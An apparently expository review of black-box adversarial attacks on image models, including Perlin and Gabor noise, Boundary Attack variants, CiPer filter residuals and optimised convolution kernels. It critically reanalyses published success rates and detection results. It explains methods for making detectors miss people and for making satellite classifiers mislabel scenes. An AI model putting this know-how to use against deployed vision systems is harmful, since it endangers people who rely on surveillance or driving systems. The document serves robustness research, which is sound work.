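Raising the limit from 100 to 1,000 queries increased the Bayesian search's success rate by only 1.2 percentage points. Co and colleagues take this as a sign that the formula can't produce a pattern that works on the remaining images. The bandit attack can change every pixel value separately, and with enough queries it succeeded more often.

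Tang and colleagues also found that Bayesian search was more effective than choosing patterns at random on ImageNet. Random Perlin patterns caused errors on 6,610 of 10,000 images, and patterns found by Bayesian search caused errors on 7,937.

#### "100 times fewer queries"

Co and colleagues describe their attack as needing 100 times fewer queries than existing methods, based on averages of 8.4 queries for the Perlin search and 888 for the bandit attack. Both averages include only successful attacks. The bandit attack was also allowed ten times as many queries and succeeded on more images, including difficult ones that raised its average. When both attacks were limited to 100 queries, the averages were 7.0 and 29.0, a ratio of about four, but the bandit attack then failed on most images.

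Counting the queries spent on failed attacks gives a fairer comparison. If every failed attack runs to its limit, the Perlin search with a limit of 1,000 queries needs about 86 per success, and the bandit attack with a limit of 10,000 needs about 1,208, or 14 times as many. With a limit of 100 for both, the bandit attack needs about 12 times as many.

The comparison also leaves out attacks that aim for a particular wrong label. Any error counted as a success, which favours a pattern that already fools the network on nearly half of the images before any search.

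### Attacks that see only the top label

Perlin noise can also speed up an attack that isn't limited to a four-parameter formula. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) used it in *Guessing Smart* to improve the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's top label. To make a classifier label a photograph of a bell as an ocarina, this attack starts from a real picture of an ocarina. It moves this picture towards the bell in small steps, each with a random sideways change, and keeps a step only if the label is still "ocarina". The result should look like the bell but still be labelled an ocarina.

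The original attack draws the sideways change independently for every pixel. Brunner and colleagues draw a smooth Perlin pattern instead. They also tried a mask that concentrates the change on regions where the two pictures still differ, and gradients from another network. They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target label. An attack succeeded if the root-mean-square change was at most 5% of the pixel scale, or about 13 out of 255. The success rates were:

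| Additions to the Boundary Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 15,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 17% | 33% |
| Perlin noise | 8% | 31% | 57% |
| Mask | 4% | 22% | 44% |
| Perlin noise and mask | 9% | 46% | 80% |
| Perlin noise, mask and gradients | 10% | 48% | 85% |

Of the three additions, Perlin noise helped the most on its own. The attack still needs thousands of queries, compared with about seven for the Bayesian search. But its task is much harder, because the attacker sees no probabilities and has to make the classifier output one particular label out of 1,000.

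Brunner and colleagues also tried random guessing against the five strongest defended models in a 2018 competition, using 64×64-pixel images and 1,000 queries per image. Any wrong label counted as a success. The median size of the smallest successful perturbation was 11.15 with independent pixel noise and 4.28, or 62% less, with Perlin noise. This supports their view that smooth patterns have an advantage against defended models, many of which resist fine-grained noise well.

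They later made Google's commercial image-labelling service classify a person as a bear after 346 queries. They demonstrated this on one photograph, and the perturbation was still visible.

### Small images

Procedural noise seems to work less well as a universal perturbation on small images. Tang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to about 80% accuracy and attacked it with Perlin noise. When they searched for a separate pattern for each image, they succeeded on 9,997 of the 10,000 test images. Random patterns succeeded on only 29.16%, even though their parameters came from the range where the search had succeeded. They conclude that Perlin noise is no longer a universal perturbation at this resolution.

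The difference between these two results exaggerates the effect of the search, because the search makes many attempts on each image and the random test makes only one. If every image had a 29.16% chance of being misclassified under each new random pattern, trying 20 patterns would cause at least one error on 99.9% of the images. Real images differ in sensitivity, so the actual share would be lower, but much of the gap could come from the number of attempts. Tang and colleagues don't state the perturbation budget. If the 29.16% includes the roughly 20% of images that the network got wrong without noise, random patterns added only about nine percentage points to the error rate.

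Yan and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 also suggest a weaker universal effect. Four-dimensional simplex noise with a budget of about 12 had an evasion rate of 39.0% on ResNet-50 and 21.9% on SENet, a network that learns to weight its internal channels. On ImageNet, the same noise reached 54.3% on ResNet-50. The evasion rate of Worley noise with 100 points fell from 61.6% on ImageNet to 37.0% on CIFAR-10. In a 32×32 image, 100 points leave each cell with only about ten pixels, so little of the cracked-mud texture remains.

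Tang and colleagues blame the loss of texture at low resolution, and the formula for Perlin noise shows how this loss can happen. At a lattice point, single-layer Perlin noise rises by 1 per lattice unit in the direction of the arrow, so a full cycle of the sine takes λ/φ pixels. With a lattice spacing λ of 40 pixels and φ = 4, a cycle takes 10 pixels. If the spacing shrinks to 4 pixels to fit a CIFAR-10 image, a cycle takes one pixel, which can't show both a light and a dark band.

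ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in their classes as well as their resolution. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, many of them similar, while CIFAR-10 has ten, so a small disturbance to a CIFAR-10 image has fewer wrong labels to push the classifier towards. Neither study varied the resolution while keeping the classes the same. The competition results of Brunner and colleagues also show that smooth Perlin noise can be far more effective than independent pixel noise at 64×64 pixels, at least when the attacker can try many patterns on each image.

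### Object detectors

An object detector draws boxes around the objects in a picture and labels each one. Researchers usually score it by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1. mAP combines precision, the share of the boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of the objects that the detector finds. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the object's true position.

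Co and colleagues added 1,000 random patterns of each type to 1,000 street, home and nature photographs from the MS COCO collection and ran the detector YOLO v3 on them. With random ±16 noise, the mean average precision (mAP) stayed around 0.34. Three quarters of the Perlin patterns at least halved the mAP, and one Gabor pattern lowered it to 0.09.

For people, recall fell sharply while precision rose slightly. The detector drew fewer boxes, so the noise mostly hid people rather than creating false detections. This matters for surveillance and self-driving cars, where a missed person can be worse than a false alarm. For zebras, both measures fell. For backpacks, books and toasters, the scores improved, possibly because the test images contained few of these objects.

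In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2025) attacked the newer YOLOv5 on 999 photographs of vehicles. They used one Perlin setting with a budget of 30 and kept only the sign of the noise, so nearly every pixel value moved by the full 30. The mAP fell 43%, from 0.289 to 0.164.

This confirms that a later version of YOLO is also vulnerable, but the evidence is weaker than in the YOLO v3 experiment. The budget was almost twice as large, and Song and colleagues didn't test random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the Perlin pattern and how much from the amount of noise. The scores also aren't comparable, because Song and colleagues average over stricter overlap requirements than Co and colleagues used. At Co and colleagues' requirement, an overlap of 0.5, YOLOv5's score fell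 from 0.486 to 0.278.

### Clouds in satellite images

In most of these attacks, the attacker tries to keep the noise faint. In a satellite image, the attacker can leave it visible if it looks like clouds, because people expect to see clouds there. *Cloud Adversarial Example Generation for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses Perlin noise to draw clouds that make a classifier mislabel the scene below.

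They blend the cloud into the picture with the formula

new value = old value · (1 − M) + cloud value · M

where M is the thickness of the cloud at that pixel, from 0 for clear sky to 1 for complete cover. With an old value of 100, a cloud value of 220 and M = 0.3, the new value is 136. The change of 36 would break a budget of 16, but to a person it looks like thin cloud.

The attacker has to control the shape of the cloud, which depends on the arrows at the lattice points. A lattice of n×n squares has (n + 1)² arrows, and a realistic cloud needs several lattices of different fineness. Searching over all the arrows would take too many queries. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a generator network that turns a short list of numbers into five lattices of arrows. To keep the clouds looking natural, they trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish its lattices from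 randomly generated ones. The attacker then searches over the list of numbers, along with five weights for mixing the layers and the cloud's overall thickness.

The search uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate clouds, creates new ones by combining and altering existing ones, and retains those that score better. The score is the classifier's probability for the true label plus a penalty for changing the picture too much. Like the Bayesian search, this method needs the model's probabilities but not its weights.

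Ma and colleagues report a strong attack that uses queries efficiently. But a cloud can hide what a person would need to see. If it covers the only runway in a picture of an airport, the classifier's mistake is no longer an adversarial error in the usual sense. The penalty for large changes makes such concealment less likely but doesn't rule it out, so a test of such an attack should include people labelling the cloudy pictures.

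### Why the patterns work

Researchers have proposed three compatible explanations for the success of procedural noise, based on low-level features, texture and the width of the bands.

#### Low-level features

The early layers of a convolutional network apply small filters that respond to simple features such as edges, stripes and spots of colour. Later layers combine these responses into more complex features. Co and colleagues suggest that procedural noise activates many of the early filters across the whole picture and so disturbs everything the network computes from them.

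Filters that networks learn from photographs often look like Gabor kernels, which fits this idea. So does an attack by Valentin Khrulkov and Ivan Oseledets, who looked for the perturbation s that most changes the output fᵢ of a chosen layer i:

maximise ‖fᵢ(x + s) − fᵢ(x)‖, with the size of s fixed

Perturbations aimed at early layers fooled the networks most often, and they looked like procedural noise. Their effect on early layers also explains why they transfer between models, since networks with different architectures can learn similar early filters from the same photographs.

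All of this evidence is indirect, because it rests on visual resemblance and patterns of errors. None of these studies measured what procedural noise does inside the network. In their Gabor study, Co and colleagues propose measuring hidden-layer responses as future work. If the explanation is right, Perlin noise should change the responses of early layers much more than random noise of the same strength does.

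#### Texture bias

Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape, so a network might label a picture by the texture of the noise. Some of the wrong labels suggest this, such as the "brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" that Co and colleagues often got with Perlin noise. Tang and colleagues found that the labels changed with the noise settings. One group of Perlin patterns produced mostly "brain coral", "spider web" and "shower curtain", while another with a much finer lattice produced "doormat", "fountain" and "television".

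But most errors aren't like this. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label was assigned to at most 10% of the images. The strongest Gabor pattern on Inception v3 had an evasion rate of 61.8%, and 37.8% of its errors were "window screen". Another Gabor pattern reached 58.9%, but its most common label, "quilt", made up only 6.0% of the errors. A pattern can evidently cause almost as many errors without looking like any particular class. Texture bias probably explains which wrong label the classifier chooses in some cases, but it doesn't explain why the classifier gets so many images wrong.

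Co and colleagues also argue that texture can't be the main cause because the noise works on YOLO v3, which has to locate objects as well as name them. This argument is weaker, since a detector could still use texture to locate and name an object.

#### The width of the bands

For Perlin noise, Co and colleagues found that a higher sine frequency φ, which makes the bands thinner, correlated with more errors on the four ordinary classifiers. The link was also strong on YOLO v3, where φ's correlations with mAP, precision and recall were all below −0.72. A median filter, which smooths away fine detail, weakened Perlin noise more than Gabor noise.

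Gabor noise showed the opposite trend. Wider stripes caused more errors on every classifier, with correlations of at least 0.52 between stripe width and evasion rate. So finer patterns are not always more harmful. Perhaps bands of medium width work best, and random settings tend to make Perlin bands too wide and Gabor bands too thin. Co and colleagues didn't test this, and the linear correlations they report would not reveal a peak at medium widths.

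The adversarially trained network was more vulnerable to broad patterns of both types. For Gabor noise, the correlation with stripe width rose to 0.90. Co and colleagues suspect that gradient-based attacks produce mostly fine perturbations, so training on them protects mainly against fine noise. Brunner and colleagues' tests fit this explanation, since smooth Perlin noise succeeded against defended models. The most harmful width therefore seems to depend on how the model was trained, so a developer who tests only one width could miss the weakness.

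#### Other kinds of network

Co et al., Yan et al. and Tang et al. attacked only convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and learns how to combine information from all of them, so it need not have the same early filters. If transformers were just as sensitive to procedural noise, convolutional filters could not be the whole explanation. A search for such tests from 2025 and 2026 found none. The three groups also didn't test vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words.

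## Extracting noise from the image with a filter

In *Noise Is Inside Me!*, Agarwal, Vatsa and colleagues (2020) took the perturbation from the photograph itself, whereas a procedural pattern stays the same for every photograph. They call their method camera inspired perturbations, or CiPer, because they regard the extracted pattern as noise that the camera and the surroundings left in the picture.

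The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs a filter F, such as a blur, over the image I.
2. Subtracting the filtered copy from the original leaves the noise residual, N = I − F(I).
3. The attacker multiplies the residual by a strength φ and either adds it to the image (CiPer-P) or subtracts it (CiPer-S).

CiPer-P: I′ = I + φ·N

CiPer-S: I′ = I − φ·N

Here φ is a strength, not the sine frequency of Perlin noise. The attacker needs no weights, gradients or queries. The attack takes only one filter pass and one addition, so Agarwal and colleagues say it can run in real time.

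The strength φ scales the residual but does not cap the change to each pixel, as a perturbation budget would. The residual is close to zero in a clear blue sky, so the attack changes almost nothing there, but it can be large at a sharp outline. For a single white pixel on a black background, averaging over a 3×3 window gives a residual of 8/9 of the full scale, and with φ = 0.5 the pixel changes by 113 out of 255. To stay within a budget of 16, the attacker would have to clip the result.

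### The filters

CiPer works with many filters, including these:

- The averaging filter replaces each pixel with the mean of a small window around it.
- The integral filter also works on windows, but gets their sums from a table of running totals, which saves time when windows are large.
- The Gaussian filter takes a weighted mean in which nearer pixels count for more.
- The median filter sorts the values in the window and picks the middle one.
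- The Laplacian filter adds up the four neighbours of a pixel and subtracts the pixel four times, which gives zero in even areas and large values at edges.

Unlike the other four filters, the Laplacian doesn't produce a smoother copy of the image. In a uniform area with a value of 100, its output is 0, so the formula gives a residual of 100. That residual is mostly the picture itself, and if the formula is taken literally, CiPer-S with φ = 0.5 would darken the area to 50. With the other four filters, the attack's effect follows from the formula.

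### Blurring and sharpening

Putting the definition of N into the formula for CiPer-S gives

I − φ·(I − F(I)) = (1 − φ)·I + φ·F(I)

With φ between 0 and 1, this is a mixture of the original and its smoothed copy, or in other words a blurred picture. The same step for CiPer-P gives

I + φ·(I − F(I)) = (1 + φ)·I − φ·F(I)

This is unsharp masking, a standard way of sharpening photographs. It exaggerates whatever the smoothing would have removed.

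Both effects appear in a row of four pixels. Suppose their values, on a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, so there is an edge in the middle. The filter is a three-pixel average that repeats the outermost values at the ends, and φ is 0.5.

| Version | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Filtered copy | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
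| Residual N | 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| CiPer-P (sharpened) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| CiPer-S (blurred) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The step at the edge was 0.6. CiPer-P raises it to 0.8 and CiPer-S lowers it to 0.4.

This reading of CiPer is inferred from the formula and assumes that N keeps its sign. *Noise Is Inside Me!* also mentions an absolute difference, which would turn the −0.2 into 0.2. Adding half of that gives 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, and subtracting it gives 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.8. The step at the edge is still 0.6, but both pixels beside it are now lighter or darker, so the attack draws a faint bright or dark line along every outline instead of blurring or sharpening it.

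Two later papers support the signed version. In 2022, four researchers from the original group again described the method, as subtracting the filtered image from the clean one, and did not mention absolute values. Warnecke and Rieck describe the attack as using image filters for blur. The average brightness of the published pictures could settle the question, because a signed residual from an averaging filter barely changes it, while an absolute residual shifts it.

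The median filter fits the scheme less neatly. A three-pixel median returns the four pixels above unchanged, including the edge, so the residual is zero. But if a thin line of 0.8 runs through an area of 0.2, the median removes it, and the residual at the line is 0.6. CiPer-P with φ = 0.5 would raise the line to 1.1, which clips to 1. With this filter, the attack therefore leaves long, clean edges unchanged and exaggerates specks, thin lines and corners.

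### Which details change

An averaging filter affects fine detail much more than coarse detail. For stripes that repeat every p pixels, a three-pixel average keeps this fraction of their contrast:

H = (1 + 2·cos(2π/p)) / 3

CiPer-S multiplies the contrast by 1 − φ(1 − H), and CiPer-P by 1 + φ(1 − H). With φ = 0.5, the contrast that remains is:

| Stripes repeat every | After CiPer-S | After CiPer-P |
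|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 33% | 167% |
| 4 pixels | 67% | 133% |
| 8 pixels | 90% | 110% |
| 16 pixels | 97% | 103% |

A filter window of a given size should therefore do more harm on small images. In a CIFAR-10 image, which is 32 pixels wide, a cat's eye or a car's wheel may cover only two or three pixels, which is the scale at which the filter acts. In a 224×224 image, the same window mostly affects hair, grain and other fine texture. Procedural noise, by contrast, seemed weaker on small images in tests by Yan and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues.

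### Camera noise or picture content

Agarwal and colleagues argue that the residual contains noise from the camera and the environment. This has some support, since forensic examiners can identify cameras from similar residuals. But examiners average the residuals of many photographs, which cancels out the scenes and leaves the sensor's fixed pattern. CiPer uses the residual of a single photograph, so traces of the scene remain in it.

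The four pixels above contain no noise at all, yet their residual reaches 0.2. More generally, if the image is a scene S plus noise n, an averaging filter gives

N = (S − F(S)) + (n − F(n))

The first part is fine detail in the scene and the second is noise. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 2 out of 255, subtracting a 3×3 average reduces its standard deviation to about 1.9. Next to an edge like the one in the example, the scene contributes 51 to the residual. Even if only one pixel in twenty lies beside such an edge, the scene accounts for about 97% of the residual's mean square.

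CiPer-S is a more basic problem for the camera-noise explanation. If the residual is noise, subtracting half of it should make the image cleaner. In this example, CiPer-S with φ = 0.5 lowers the standard deviation of the noise from 2 to about 1.2. But CiPer-S with an averaging filter greatly reduced accuracy on both CIFAR datasets. If the residual is signed, added camera noise can't have caused this loss, and lost detail is the more likely cause.

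CiPer-P amplifies the noise, but only to a standard deviation of about 2.9. In tests by Co and colleagues, random noise of ±16 lowered Inception v3's accuracy by less than five percentage points. Those tests used a different network and larger images, but the noise was more than five times as strong.

A direct test would use computer-generated pictures, which have no camera noise. If CiPer caused as many errors on them as on photographs, the attack would not depend on camera noise.

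### Loss of accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues tested CiPer on five datasets with five convolutional networks, among them ResNet-50, VGG-16 and VGG-Face, a face-recognition network. They also used networks of their own design. They report that the attack lowered the accuracy of every network.

For the deeper of the custom networks, CiPer-S with the averaging filter had these effects:

| Image set | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss in points | Loss as a share of clean accuracy |
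|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.5% | 67.8% | 20.7 | 23% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 34.8% | 30.3 | 47% |

On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and 64×64-pixel images, VGG-16 lost more than 33% under CiPer-P with the median filter. So both directions of the attack can do damage, and which works better may depend on the filter, the network and the images.

The attack lowered the network's accuracy by ten more points on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Resolution can't explain the difference, because the images in both datasets are the same size. The larger number of classes in CIFAR-100 probably can, since a blurred maple is easier to confuse with an oak than with a truck. The network's lower clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 also suggests that more of its correct answers were correct by only a narrow margin.

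These losses are substantial for an attack that uses no information about the model, but they don't show that the model is vulnerable to anything unusual. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* lists blur, Gaussian noise and rotations among the common perturbations to which neural networks are sensitive. If CiPer-S is a blur, the pictures it produces still count as adversarial examples, but its results belong as much with research on common corruptions as with research on attacks.

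The networks are also weak by present standards. Strong networks now classify over 99% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 88.5% here. The 2020 results can't show whether a better network would keep more of its accuracy under a mild blur or rely even more on fine detail.

The result rows for the averaging filter and the integral filter are identical. This is expected if both filters used the same window, because they compute the same mean in different ways. If the windows differed, identical figures would suggest a copying error. Either way, the two rows count as one result, and the range of effective filters is narrower than it appears from the list.

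### Comparisons with other noise

An attack should be compared with others of the same strength, since almost any disturbance causes errors if it is large enough. Agarwal and colleagues compared CiPer with Gaussian noise, which changes each pixel by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. But they compared the best of many filter variants with single levels of noise, and a higher level would have caused more errors.

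An attacker can use any one filter without access to the model, but finding the filter that works best on a particular network requires running images through that network or a similar one. The strongest result for each network therefore applies to an attacker who has already tested the alternatives. An attacker with one attempt and no access to the model should expect the result of a typical variant.

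In the other comparison, a universal perturbation computed on CIFAR-10 and added to CIFAR-100 images caused a loss of 10%, against 33.2% for CiPer. This is a fair test for an attacker who has neither the target network nor its training data. However, it puts the universal perturbation at a disadvantage, because the pattern was fitted to different images and classes, while CiPer extracted a new residual from each CIFAR-100 image. An attacker with access to a CIFAR-100 network could compute a new universal pattern for it, which might give quite different results.

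Procedural noise would have been a closer comparison for CiPer-S, because it needs neither a model nor training data. On CIFAR-10, four-dimensional simplex noise had an evasion rate of 39.0% on the ResNet-50 that Yan and colleagues attacked. CiPer-S left the custom network with an error rate of 32.2%. The figures are similar, but the networks and noise strengths differ too much to rank the two methods.

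#### Edge maps against noise of equal strength

No independent group appears to have repeated the CiPer experiments. In the closest test, Warnecke and Rieck used standard filters to extract edge maps from ImageNet images, then subtracted each map from its source image. They later used filters that they optimised against a model.

Their test is relevant because a CiPer residual is a kind of edge map. Subtracting a 3×3 average from an image is the same as applying a filter with a weight of 8/9 in the centre and −1/9 at each of the eight surrounding positions. These weights add to zero, so the output is zero in uniform areas and large at edges and specks.

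Warnecke and Rieck used two edge filters, Sobel and Laplacian of Gaussian. The Sobel filter measures how fast brightness changes horizontally and vertically, then combines the two into one number:

S = √(Sₓ² + Sᵧ²)

The Sobel edge value is never negative, so subtracting it darkens both sides of an edge. The Sobel attack is therefore more like CiPer-S with an absolute difference than like a blur. Subtracting the edges worked slightly better than adding them.

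The experiment tested the attack against VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception v3, using 5,000 pictures from ImageNet V2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes. For one photograph of an espresso machine, the predicted label was "spatula" at low strength, then changed to "wok", "cowboy hat" and "drum" as the strength rose.

For comparison, they subtracted random noise from the same images. They used absolute values of Gaussian noise so that the noise, like the edge map, would only darken pixels. For each strength of the edge attack, they searched for the noise level that gave the same peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), and therefore the same mean squared change. The noise caused more errors than the edges on VGG-13, about as many on ResNet-50 and slightly fewer on Inception v3.

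Warnecke and Rieck advise caution with this result, because the noise alters every pixel while the edge map alters only a small part of the picture. This difference matters more for how the change looks than for its total amount, which was the same for both. At equal strength, a pattern taken from the image's own edges had no consistent advantage over random noise. Perlin noise did much better against random noise in a comparison by Co and colleagues, who gave the random noise the largest change that the budget allowed.

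At a PSNR of 20 decibels, the Sobel attack changed 27% of VGG-13's predictions. Warnecke and Rieck also state that blurring filters can't match their optimised filters at the same PSNR. But the experiments they describe start from edge filters and don't include CiPer's averaging or median filters, so it's still unclear how CiPer compares with equally strong noise.

### Visual quality

Agarwal and colleagues judged the altered pictures with automatic quality scores, calculated by comparing each picture with its original. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they can differ from people's own judgements of quality.

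PSNR doesn't show whether an image has been blurred or sharpened. CiPer-P and CiPer-S change each pixel by the same amount in opposite directions, so they have the same PSNR unless some values clip at black or white. But a viewer may well find a slightly sharpened photograph better than the original and a slightly blurred one worse.

The score also averages over the whole picture. In the four-pixel example, two pixels change by 0.1, which gives a PSNR of 23 decibels. If only 5% of the pixels in a photograph changed by that much, the PSNR would be 33 decibels and the picture would count as close to the original, even though a change of 0.1 is 25.5 out of 255, well above the budget of 16 in most procedural-noise experiments. People tend to notice changes less at edges and in busy textures than in a clear sky, so a CiPer picture may look cleaner than one with Perlin bands, but only a test with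 viewers could establish this.

An attacker may care more about making an altered image look ordinary than about keeping it close to the original. Blurred and sharpened photographs are common, so a person who notices the change has no reason to suspect an attack.

### Later work and detection

*WaveTransform* (Anshumaan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020), a later paper from the same group, uses a wavelet transform to split an image into bands of coarse and fine detail and creates adversarial noise for these bands. CiPer does this only implicitly, since its residual is mostly fine detail.

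*Crafting Adversarial Perturbations via Transformed Image Component Swapping* (2022) also aims to cause errors without knowing the network, by manipulating the components of an image. Its main attack then adds a PGD perturbation. This combination reached a success rate of up to 88.5% on ImageNet against networks it wasn't designed for, compared with 53.8% for the best earlier attack. Because PGD uses gradients, the figure doesn't show how much manipulating the image achieves by itself.

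CiPer also appears in a study of detection, *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples* (Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues, 2022), which altered 3,000 ImageNet photographs with each of several attacks. Two of these attacks, NI+ and NI− (for "naturally inherited" noise), add or subtract a filter residual. The researchers cite a different paper of theirs from 2020 for this method, but their description matches CiPer. They then trained networks to distinguish altered pictures from clean ones, using half of the pictures for training and half for testing.

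A detector trained on the same kind of attack identified NI+ and NI− almost perfectly. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the change in the images' frequency content, the balance between coarse and fine detail, which blurring and sharpening would alter.

They also trained detectors on one direction and tested them on the other. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability, in per cent, that the detector rates a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50.

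| Detector | Trained on NI+, tested on NI− | Trained on NI−, tested on NI+ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 70.4 | 62.6 |
| DenseNet121 | 91.6 | 94.0 |
| MobileNet | 87.1 | 86.2 |
| Inception v3 | 62.6 | 82.6 |
| Xception | 46.8 | 40.2 |

If NI+ sharpens and NI− blurs, a detector that has learned to flag unusually sharp pictures should rate blurred ones as less suspicious than clean ones. Xception's scores, both below 50, are consistent with this. DenseNet121 and MobileNet must have learned something the two directions share, perhaps a trace of the filter itself. The results therefore neither confirm nor rule out that NI+ sharpens and NI− blurs.

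Detectors trained only on PGD examples also did better than guessing, with scores between 72 and 87 for the two CiPer variants. Detectors trained on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that fool ResNet-50, scored between 61 and 74. Agarwal and colleagues take the ImageNet-A result as a sign that natural and filter-based adversarial examples share features. A simpler explanation may be that the ImageNet-A photographs, which come from several image-hosting websites, differ from ordinary ImageNet pictures in sharpness or compression, and that the detectors learned to respond to that difference.

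High detection scores are also weak evidence that such a detector would be useful in practice. The experiment compared filtered pictures with clean ImageNet photographs and did not include harmless edited ones. Many phones sharpen photographs automatically, and many ordinary photographs are slightly out of focus, so a detector that flags sharpening or blur as an attack could reject many legitimate pictures.

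## Fitting an image filter to the classifier

After testing fixed edge filters, Warnecke and Rieck tried a second attack that also uses a small filter, but an optimiser chooses its weights.

The choice of edges comes from research on saliency maps, which mark the pixels most important to a classifier's decision. These maps often look like edge maps, and under certain conditions they equal the gradient that FGSM uses. When they do, adding an edge map to a photograph is a rough FGSM step that requires no model. Fitting the filter's weights to a model could improve the approximation.

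### Convolution with a 3×3 kernel

A 3×3 kernel is a grid of nine weights. To apply it, a program centres the grid on a pixel, multiplies each of the nine pixel values underneath by its weight and adds up the products. Doing this at every pixel is a convolution. (Strictly, a convolution first rotates the kernel by 180 degrees, but that makes almost no difference here.) One of the kernels fitted to ResNet-50 looks like this:

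| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.54 | 0.80 | −0.53 |
| Middle | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bottom | −0.51 | 0.81 | −0.53 |

Suppose one pixel has a value of 160 and all the pixels around it have a value of 100. The nine weights add up to 0.10, so the shared grey level of 100 contributes 10. The extra 60 in the centre contributes −60, and the total is −50.

The attack adds this output to the photograph. Warnecke and Rieck print each kernel divided by its largest weight, which hides its real strength. With an assumed strength of 0.2, the changes are:

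| Pixel | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The bright pixel | 160 | 150 |
| The four pixels directly beside it | 100 | 112 |
| The four pixels diagonal to it | 100 | 96 |
| The grey area further away | 100 | 102 |

### Choosing the weights

The optimiser looks for the kernel k that solves

minimise over k: −[sum over images x of J(θ, x + x∗k, f(x))] + λ·‖k‖²

Here x∗k is the convolution, J the loss, θ the model's weights and f(x) the label the model gives the unaltered image. Minimising the negative loss pushes the model away from that label, so the attacker needs no true labels. The second term penalises large kernel weights. This keeps the kernel weak on average but, as with CiPer, does not cap the change to any pixel.

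Each colour channel has its own kernel, so a 3×3 filter has 27 weights and a 5×5 filter has 75. Earlier attacks trained networks with 3.4 to 233.7 million weights to produce the perturbation. Adding the outputs of several kernels would gain nothing, because a single kernel containing the sums of their weights gives the same result. To improve the method, an attacker would need a non-linear step between convolutions, which Warnecke and Rieck propose as future work.

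They used up to 3,000 new photographs for fitting and 2,000 for validation, and tested the kernels on the same pictures they had used to test the edge filters. Because λ doesn't determine the strength exactly, they fitted kernels with many λ values between 0 and 0.1 and picked those that gave a PSNR closest to 20 decibels.

### How often the kernels work

At this strength, the Sobel edge filter changed 27% of VGG-13's predictions, while a kernel fitted on only 100 photographs changed 56%. With 1,000 photographs, the fitted kernels changed about twice as many predictions as the Sobel filter on ResNet-50 and three times as many on Inception v3. Random noise had roughly matched the Sobel filter on these two networks, so the fitted kernels probably beat equally strong noise there. On VGG-13, noise had beaten the Sobel filter, so the fitted kernels' advantage over noise is less certain.

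The paper's abstract gives overall success rates of 30% to 80% for 3×3 kernels, but the introduction gives 45% to 94%. These are fooling ratios, not losses of accuracy. The paper also has the letters X and Y where two results should be. Until a corrected version appears, the lower range is safer to quote.

The strength also affects what a viewer would notice. Warnecke and Rieck describe the changes at 30 decibels, a root-mean-square change of about 8 out of 255, as imperceptible. At 20 decibels they could see blurred spots.

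Many of the wrong labels were the same. When a 5×5 kernel fooled ResNet-50 at 30 decibels, 39.1% of the new labels were "window screen", and no other label exceeded 1.6%. At 20 decibels, the most common were "swing" (20.1%) and "mountain bike" (10.4%). The strongest Gabor pattern of Co and colleagues also produced "window screen" most often, on a different network. Both attacks may leave a fine mesh in the picture, but nobody has tested this.

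### What the kernels change

Warnecke and Rieck compare the ResNet-50 kernel to the Laplacian of Gaussian, a standard edge filter with the same arrangement of signs, but say that they can't yet explain how their kernels work. Some of it follows from the weights. The table shows the output of the ResNet-50 kernel above for simple patterns in which dark pixels are 0 and bright ones 1:

| Pattern | Output at a bright pixel | Output at a dark pixel |
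|---|---|---|
| Long vertical edge | 0.35 | −0.26 |
| Long diagonal edge | −0.96 | 1.08 |
| Single bright dot | −1.00 | about 0.80 directly beside the dot |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | −3.11 | 3.21 |

The kernel has surprisingly little effect on straight vertical or horizontal edges, even though the attack grew out of edge detection. It responds most strongly to detail that alternates from pixel to pixel, as in a checkerboard. Adding the output at a strength of 0.16 would turn the checkerboard a nearly even grey, and at 0.2 its light and dark squares would swap.

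The paper shows nine 3×3 kernels, one for each colour channel of three networks. All nine have a negative centre, and 35 of the 36 weights directly above, below or beside the centres are positive. Such a kernel subtracts part of a pixel's value and adds part of its neighbours' values, much as a blur does. The fitted kernels are therefore related to CiPer-S, the fixed-filter attack from 2020, although most also have negative corners, unlike an ordinary blur.

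### Transfer between networks

A fitted kernel also works on other networks. The next table gives the success rate as a percentage of what the target's own kernel achieved, first at 20 and then at 30 decibels:

| Kernel fitted to | Used on VGG-13 | Used on ResNet-50 | Used on Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13 | 100 / 100 | 102 / 98 | 96 / 102 |
| ResNet-50 | 93 / 50 | 100 / 100 | 82 / 51 |
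| Inception v3 | 86 / 91 | 69 / 75 | 100 / 100 |

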